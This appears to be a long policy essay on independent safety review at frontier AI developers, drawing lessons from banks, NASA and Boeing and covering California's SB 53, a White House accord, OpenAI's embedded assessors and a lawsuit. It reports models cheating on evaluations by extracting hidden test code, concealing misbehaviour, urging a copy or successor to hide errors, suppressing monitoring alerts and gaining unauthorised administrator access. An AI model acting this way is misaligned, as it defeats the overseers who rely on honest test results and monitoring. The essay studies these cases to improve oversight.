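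Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive complaints from staff. If an engineer thought Harrier was dangerous and her manager had threatened to dismiss her, she could go to an auditor, who doesn't report to management but is allowed to see confidential information. The auditors could then take the matter to the board. He notes that receiving complaints isn't a typical job for internal auditors.

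He acknowledges limits to both proposals. He describes his case for the three lines as mostly theoretical. Because AI developers do more research than most companies and their products carry a wider range of risks, he doubts that evidence from other industries would settle whether the three lines would work for them. Much also depends on how a company sets up the three lines. He thinks it is hard to judge whether internal audit would have prevented OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

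Internal audit would also slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT‑4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers a delay like this good for society and perhaps for the company, but researchers may resent it, and managers may press the auditors to hurry. Because senior management could capture the internal auditors, he also wants outside auditors, and he thinks regulation will eventually be necessary because companies should not assess their own work.

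The shortage of people and methods may be the hardest limit to fix quickly. Few people know both AI and internal audit, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or both. When Schuett wrote, no audit method for frontier AI existed, and he expected any new one to go out of date soon. Harrier's auditors could check whether the company had followed its own test procedure, but they would have no settled standard for judging whether the procedure was good enough.

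## Which technical safety judgements the financial models fit

Banks can settle many disagreements about risk by seeing how loans turn out. If a credit officer thinks a loan is too risky and the bank makes it anyway, the borrower either repays or doesn't, and after a few thousand loans the bank has a good idea of whose judgement to trust. Reviewers at a frontier developer seldom get that kind of feedback, so banks' review arrangements suit some of the reviewers' work much better than the rest.

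### Conditions that help banks

It is practical for a bank to separate risk review from business because it can measure its losses, has records of earlier ones, shares standards with other banks, can hire qualified reviewers from outside the unit that takes the risk, and has a supervisor that backs those reviewers. Frontier developers meet these five conditions poorly, though banks don't fully meet them either.

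A bad loan loses a bank money, so the loan officer and the credit officer can debate the risk in dollars. If criminals used Harrier in a cyberattack, the victims could add up their losses, but it would be hard to estimate how much damage the criminals would have done without it. Other dangers are even harder to measure. In its governance framework, OpenAI says its approach to manipulation and most of its risk levels for loss of control are exploratory. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Banks have a milder version of this problem with assets that rarely trade, such as the mortgage securities that many of them couldn't value in 2008.

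Past data are even scarcer. A bank that has made 1,000 similar mortgages and seen 20 default can be fairly confident that the true default rate is between about 1% and 3%. A developer that has released 30 models without a catastrophe knows much less. Even if every release carried a 9.5% risk of catastrophe, the developer would have about a 1-in-20 chance of releasing all 30 without one. Harrier may also be more capable than all 30, in which case their record is weak evidence about its risk. Bank records can mislead in the same way. Silicon Valley Bank had years of data on its depositors, but those data did not prepare it for the run that caused it to fail.

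As Schuett explains, an auditor compares something with existing criteria. Financial auditors have recognised accounting standards, so two auditors who examine the same accounts should broadly agree. No such standard determines whether Harrier is too good at hacking, and each developer writes its own thresholds. Even the same test can give different results depending on who runs it. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Banks also agree more about their accounts than about their internal risk estimates, and two banks can estimate quite different losses on the same portfolio.

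Banks have a much larger pool of qualified reviewers than AI developers do, though they also have trouble finding people to review their most complicated products. A bank can hire a credit officer from a competitor and expect her to be useful within weeks. But most people who could judge Harrier's tests already work for a frontier developer, and many own shares in one. Outsiders with the right skills still need unusual access. For its June evaluation, METR received a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own software for running it.

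A bank's risk officer also knows that a government examiner may read her memo and ask why nobody acted on it. METR had no such examiner. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions for them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A bank can't stop its supervisor from reaching a conclusion, although supervisors can be slow to act, as Silicon Valley Bank's were.

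### Five kinds of judgement

"Safety judgement" covers several tasks, and a developer that wants to copy banks needs to know which one it is dealing with.

| Task | Question about Harrier | Closest financial arrangement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that staff followed a procedure | Did the testers run every required test? | Internal audit | Good |
| Checking a score against a threshold | Is the hacking score over the limit? | Lending and trading limits | Good if the scoring rule is fixed and sound |
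| Challenging the validity of a test | Does the test measure the ability to carry out real attacks? | Independent validation of models | Partial |
| Judging residual risk on thin evidence | How likely is a serious attack with the filters in place? | Chief risk officer with access to the board | Weak |
| Accepting that risk for others | Should strangers have to bear it? | None within the bank | None |

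Internal audit suits the first task because an auditor can do it by checking records. She can see from the logs whether Harrier's testers ran all 40 required tests, even if she couldn't have designed any of them. There is also some evidence from a related field. Schuett cites a 2012 study by Steinbart and colleagues, which found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security.

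Limits suit the second task for a similar reason. A bank sets a trader's limit in advance, and someone who doesn't share in the trader's profits checks the trader's position against it. Harrier's developer could have a separate unit check Harrier's test scores against the thresholds and automatically stop the launch if a score were too high. But someone has to produce the scores first, and METR's evaluation shows how much can depend on that step.

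### Three results from one evaluation

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT‑5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to a day.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

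For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two without cheating, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards those five tasks. Tasks of this length would fall within the model's time horizon only if cheating counted as success.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success can overstate the ability the task was meant to measure, though it may reflect the model's skill at breaking into things. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

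If these were Harrier's results, and its developer required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Harrier would be under the limit by METR's usual rule and over it by the other two. An auditor could confirm that METR had followed its usual rule, and could reread a sample of the transcripts to check whether it had labelled cheating consistently. She could not determine from these checks whether 11.3, 71 or 270 hours was the right number to compare with the limit. Fixing the rule in advance would stop the developer from choosing whichever result it liked, but in this case the fixed rule also gives the most convenient result for the developer.

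METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not think the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, and more useful than reporting 11.3 hours without comment. But a trend is least helpful for spotting a model that breaks from it, the kind a reviewer most needs to catch. METR also got the other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company under review.

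OpenAI's governance framework allows this kind of judgement. A finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how robust the test methods were. The case of GPT‑5.6 Sol supports this approach, because a company that mechanically compared 11.3 with a limit would have relied on a number its own evaluator did not trust.

The drawback of a holistic judgement is that it turns the second task into the fourth. An auditor can check whether 11.3 is less than 40, but if the company's experts weigh everything together, she can check little more than whether they met and wrote down their reasons. A developer could limit the experts' discretion by requiring them to report every defensible reading, and by treating a threshold as crossed if any reading crosses it, unless they explain in writing why that reading is wrong. This would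 produce some false alarms, but the auditor could again check the reported readings against the threshold.

### Where the fit gets worse

Effective challenge, the principle behind banks' validation of models, describes well what Harrier's developer needs for the third task. But banks have an easier way to test their models. A bank might estimate the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Over a year of about 250 trading days, it should exceed that loss two or three times. If it does so ten times, the estimate is almost certainly too low, whatever the model's designers say.

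Harrier's developer can't make such a daily comparison for its hacking test, because it can't wait for a few hundred attacks and count how many the test predicted. Reviewers have to examine the test itself. They can read transcripts for signs of cheating, reword the tasks to see whether the score changes, and compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary work. All of this requires close knowledge of how the developer built and trained the model, so the case for seating testers with the researchers is strong here.

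Judging residual risk is harder because it can be unclear whether evidence should raise or lower concern. METR saw GPT‑5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught these fairly obvious faults, so it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

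As with Astra's lower count of flags, fewer incidents could mean better behaviour or better hiding. Borrowers also hide things from a bank, but the bank didn't train them, and a borrower who can't repay eventually misses a payment. METR thinks an evaluation before release can't settle the question, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board could make sure the directors heard both interpretations, but she couldn't tell them which was correct, even if she moved to a different department.

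The last task, accepting the risk, is different in kind. A bank's directors can accept a risk of losses for its shareholders, who chose to invest and can usually sell. Regulators make the bank hold capital to absorb losses, and insurance covers most ordinary depositors. The people a cyberattack using Harrier would hurt have not agreed to the risk, and the developer might not be able to compensate them. Even if a perfectly independent reviewer honestly estimated that the launch had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 200 people, that would not give her or the chief executive the right to accept the risk on their behalf. Banking has never fully solved this problem either. The people who lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis had no say in the risks that led to it.

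### NASA's technical authority

Engineers have made life-or-death decisions on limited evidence for longer than AI developers have. NASA learned some of its lessons from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's safety staff had little independence. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, so the programme's budget affected how much safety it could "buy". After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA set one up at headquarters but left safety staff at its centres dependent on programme money. Congressional auditors criticised this in 1990, but NASA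 didn't change it. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office, and NASA expected him to assess his own work independently.

Waivers had also become routine. NASA had granted them for 3,233 (about 77%) of the 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most critical category, in which a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

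During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a foam strike. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. The engineers who ran it were new to the job, and no one from safety questioned them. This was a failure at the third task, because even a flawless calculation could have told them very little. When other engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The investigators thought NASA had the burden of proof backwards and should have required proof that the shuttle was safe.

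They recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. They also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct control over the programme's safety staff.

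The investigators drew on organisations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years or more without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms. Key headquarters staff rotate through field jobs, which helps keep their knowledge current. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. That comparison came from a presentation at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways, so it probably overstates the checks' effect.

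NASA created a centre for independent testing and analysis, then tried two versions of the technical authority. The first gave the power to named engineers called warrant holders. One of its principles was that the authority acts "as an individual, not an organization", according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). This makes it clear who is responsible, which is often uncertain with a committee. Some staff complained that the risk evaluations before the next shuttle launch were taking too long, but the manager in charge of shuttle missions praised the evaluations.

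The second version appeared in the spaceflight rules that NASA (2007) put into effect that March. It has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* say it carries out the investigators' recommendation. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, NASA's head passes the power through the chief engineer, safety chief and medical chief to the directors of NASA's centres, who delegate it to selected people. Programme managers have a separate chain of command. But the centres do much of the programmes' work, so their directors may feel more schedule pressure than the authority the investigators had in mind would have. The new rules also protected dissenting opinions, another change that NASA (2013) traces to the Columbia investigation.

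It is hard to know how much this helped. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of flying the next 22 missions without losing a crew, as it did, even if nothing had improved. NASA wasn't sure the arrangement had lasted. In 2017 it began reviewing whether it still met the intent of the Columbia report, according to minutes from NASA (2018).

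### Boeing's staff who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests or inspect aircraft on its behalf. When they do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them.

The manufacturer already employs the people who know the aircraft best, which is the same attraction as keeping Harrier's testers in the research division. The risk is also the same. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of how the company managed safety. An expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

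Boeing had reorganised in 2021 to separate the management of these employees from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some employees said their managers had treated them differently, or given them different work without being asked, after they raised concerns.

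Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones, so for them the change was only "on paper". Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career could be one of the assessors in the yearly audit of how the engineer had done their work for the FAA. An engineer who had rejected that supervisor's design would have good reason to worry about the audit.

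Separation also had drawbacks. Some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with colleagues who worked for the FAA, because others might see a heated discussion as interference. The panel thought that a lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering. It also worried that Boeing, like the FAA, was losing experienced people and not replacing them.

The FAA also did not always support its representatives. FAA staff described cases in which agency managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, without consulting either. Independent reviewers have less reason to object if the authority they rely on for support may overrule them.

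The panel did not measure how common retaliation was, and some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Its findings are good evidence that these weaknesses existed, but weaker evidence of how often they affected a decision. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

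### What these arrangements add

At NASA and Boeing, the reviewers are working engineers, which addresses the common complaint that second-line staff at banks know too little to challenge the business. This technical knowledge matters most for the third and fourth tasks. Harrier's developer could keep its best testers beside the researchers and put those testers under one senior engineer who has a fixed budget and no responsibility for launch dates.

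Control over waivers addresses a different weakness, which hurt Credit Suisse: risk staff had the facts but didn't insist on action. The Columbia investigators proposed that a programme that failed to meet a standard should need a waiver from the technical authority, so it could not go ahead if the authority did nothing. This is valuable when evidence is thin, because the people who want to launch have to supply the evidence. But it works only if the standard is good, and aerospace engineers can usually test the same part many times before they write a standard for it.

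Boeing's experience also suggests a simple way to check a reorganisation. A year later, the developer could ask its testers who actually assigns their work and who influences their pay, then compare the answers with the organisation chart. OpenAI could do this for the safety staff it moved in 2026.

Only the Boeing arrangement helps much with accepting risk on other people's behalf. Boeing employees' approvals count because the FAA can give them the power to approve, and the FAA answers to a public that includes the passengers. If a developer gave Harrier's testers the same title and independence, they would still be acting for the developer unless a public body had authorised them to act for others.

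## Legal duties, the White House accord and outside assessors

Most of the main laws on frontier AI let the developer design its own safety review and require it to publish a description. A few provisions require a particular channel, audit or division of duties. The main laws don't give a developer's testers the kind of public authority that some Boeing engineers have.

### Describing a structure and having one

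Suppose Harrier's developer lets the head of product decide alone whether a model is safe to release. If the law only requires the company to describe its structure, it can comply by publishing that fact, but if the law requires an independent reviewer, the company has to appoint one. A duty to disclose still has some force, because regulators, journalists and employees can compare the description with what the company does.

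California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and mostly imposes the first kind. A large developer has to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the governance practices it uses to make sure staff carry out its safety processes. The law doesn't specify who should review a model or whom the reviewers should answer to, but it does require the developer to follow the framework it publishes. If Harrier's developer wrote that a board committee reviews every release and then skipped the review, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible.

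SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which employees who work on the most serious risks can report a danger anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. This helps with complaints about a chief executive, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specifically cover.

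SB 53 also bans retaliation against these employees for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the ban would give little protection to an employee dismissed over what she told METR. One of OpenAI's researchers says something similar happened to him in October 2026.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. Bank supervisors are used to checking whether a risk function works, not just whether it exists, though the office will need people who understand AI. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company's published description is true, but a company with a weak framework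 could pass easily if auditors only compare it with that framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a structure. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company and to giving those people adequate resources. The Code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which is close to the three lines model with a board above it.

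The Code also describes an arrangement that it presumes to be adequate. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives and must not run research or product development. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, provides assurance. Mia Glaese could not fill the monitoring role at OpenAI under this arrangement, because she is vice-president of both research and safety. OpenAI could give the role to another executive or, since the Code allows other ways to comply, argue that a different structure suits its risks.

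### OpenAI's Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework in California and the public summary of its European one. It assigns compliance with SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company also provides the models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

This gives the EU a board to hold responsible, but that board is a long way from the work. Like the board in Aghion and Tirole's model, the Irish directors depend on others for information, and theirs has to come from another company in the group. As the provider, OpenAI Ireland could presumably refuse to offer Harrier in the EU, and the loss of revenue would get the chief executive's attention. The Irish company would have much less influence over a training run in the United States. The framework doesn't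 name the Irish directors or explain how they would hear about a disputed safety judgement.

OpenAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the framework, and a plan to correct any departures from the Code that it finds. Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days. These are sensible commitments, but the framework describes the compliance reviews in half a sentence and does not specify who conducts them or whom those people report to.

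The framework also applies "in some cases" to models that only OpenAI's staff use, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. Some decisions about internal deployment would therefore fall outside the framework even if its review structure were perfect.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft did not sign. Unlike SB 53, the accord calls for companies to have a structure, which it divides into four layers.

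| Layer | Task | Closest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking systems | First line |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Partly second line, partly internal audit |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | None, though some critics of banks want a fourth line like this |
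| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and ensure that the company fixes problems | The board |

The internal team is the hardest to place. Its work resembles internal audit, but the accord doesn't require it to be independent of management. The accord only calls for the company to "empower" the team, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Harrier's developer could therefore put the team under the head of research. If the team also helps to repair the controls, it will later check its own repairs.

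A larger gap in the accord is that it has no equivalent of a bank's second line. The internal team and the outside auditor both assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If Harrier's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, as its developer intended, both can give it a clean report. Neither is responsible for arguing that 99% is too low, or that the company should not release Harrier at all. The accord therefore mainly covers checks that auditors already do well, and it leaves each company's arrangements for judging residual risk unchanged.

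Under the accord, the board committee hears directly from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, which is better than having the chief executive summarise their findings. But the accord doesn't specify who appoints the internal team's leader, sets her pay or can dismiss her, and it doesn't give anyone a veto. The committee has to make sure that the company fixes problems. That might imply a power to delay a launch until it does, but a chief executive could also read it as permission to launch first and fix problems later.

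Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, no government certification and no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't set standards for what auditors must test. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says there is no single testing method. A developer could therefore look for an auditor with an easy test.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". That may put some pressure on the signatories, since they made their promises publicly and each can point out when a rival breaks them. A public promise can also have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If Harrier's developer told customers that an independent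 auditor checked its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

The administration may also add to the accord. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law later. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That would be around the start of February 2027. Baker Botts adds that the group is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

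### The dates agreed in December

The original accord had no deadlines. Officials announced some at a December 3 meeting with the signatories, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls.

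By the same January date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. This wording is weaker than for the other steps, which is odd because a board can call a meeting more easily than it can hire a competent auditor of frontier AI. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company could hire an auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. This might work well if the auditor helps to set demanding standards, but it would then be assessing a system it partly designed.

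Some signatories need to set up less than others to meet the accord. OpenAI's SSC, for example, already does much of what a board committee would do under the accord. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented its new outside assessments as supporting its accord commitments. Those assessments show how much can depend on the terms a developer and its assessor agree on.

### The four embedded assessments

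An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal models and records. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce develops ways to examine how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main access |
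|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, test results, safety case documents and researchers |
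| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of models during training | — | The internal workings of models |

Apollo has the widest brief. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for attempts by a model to weaken the controls on itself or its successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT‑5.6 Sol, during training, left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

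This is much earlier access than outside evaluators usually get. Until recently, companies mostly brought them in shortly before a launch. Apollo can examine intermediate versions and the rewards used to train them, so it might find the cause of a fault as well as the fault itself.

METR's brief is narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Within the chosen training run, however, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

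Transluce will review the tests themselves. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work at OpenAI's offices to assess how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. This is a good example of effective challenge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment for early 2027. If it goes ahead, Transluce will also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. No other part of the programme, as OpenAI has described it, would tell outsiders as much about whether safety review affects those decisions.

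Goodfire is least like the others, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of independence. A company that helps debug a training run is still closer to the first line than to an auditor, though its work could make OpenAI's models safer.

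Zvi also points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This task suits auditors best, and it is close to what the accord's third layer calls for. It is also simpler than the scientific questions the four assessors have been given. Nobody has been assigned to it yet, though OpenAI may hire someone else for it before the end of December.

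### Rules for interviews and publication

OpenAI controls which of its employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and isn't on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer with a complaint about her manager may decide that contacting the assessors isn't worth the risk.

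The size of the list matters even if OpenAI chooses it fairly. Suppose one researcher in a group of 100 knows of a serious fault in Harrier, and the company approves 20 of the 100 at random. The assessors have a one-in-five chance of being able to speak to her freely. If five people know, the chance of reaching at least one of them is about two in three. In practice the list won't be random, because a company will approve the people who work most closely on the subject of the assessment. That makes the assessors more likely to reach someone well informed but less likely to hear from a critic in another team.

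The assessors also face limits on publishing what they learn from those conversations. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Zvi, it can use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that the training team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo could ask for the logs and report the gap if they showed one. Without access to them, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

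Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and a published error would be unfair to the company. But the rule protects OpenAI most when the only evidence is a person's word, which is often the case when managers have pressured someone.

The rules on confidential information are similar. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. OpenAI has agreed not to do either just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. It will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

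These terms are better than METR's in June, which let OpenAI block some conclusions. Now the company can remove evidence, but Apollo can warn readers that some is missing. Apollo's main recourse in a dispute is still publicity, which is weak because a vague warning about redactions may not attract much attention and Apollo probably hopes for a second, larger project from the same company. Transluce has a stricter limit, since it can't share results with the public about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

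### What Altman promised

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Hardly anyone thinks the November programme meets this standard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee could see colleagues argue about a test result.

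The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. He has a dispute with OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the published terms are consistent with his account.

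OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting informal information confirmed. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is accurate, but the access falls short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. Still, few companies let outsiders examine an unfinished product, and starting with a limited pilot is a reasonable way to find out what goes wrong.

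Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but it wants the same access as an employee. A developer that selects what assessors see can hide a problem without lying, for example by leaving out the logs that would show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, a report that finds no subversion may not be evidence that there was none.

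Anthropic came up with the idea of embedding outside assessors, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to do it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Anthropic's plan promises assessors more access than OpenAI's, but neither plan gives them the power to halt anything. The two plans can't be compared fairly until Anthropic publishes terms as detailed as Apollo's, because OpenAI's promise also sounded generous before anyone saw the details.

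TecnoAndroid adds that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They might have, if they had examined the test environment beforehand and persuaded someone to fix it. But none of the four November briefs focuses on how OpenAI isolates models under test. An assessor who studied only the agents' reasoning might have understood the attack well afterwards without being able to prevent it.

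### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance.

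The state mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. He cites its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

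The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models got non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The figure of about 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial.

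OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and its framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Other laboratories have reported similar incidents, which weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture was unusually bad but doesn't rebut the claim that its test environment was unsafe.

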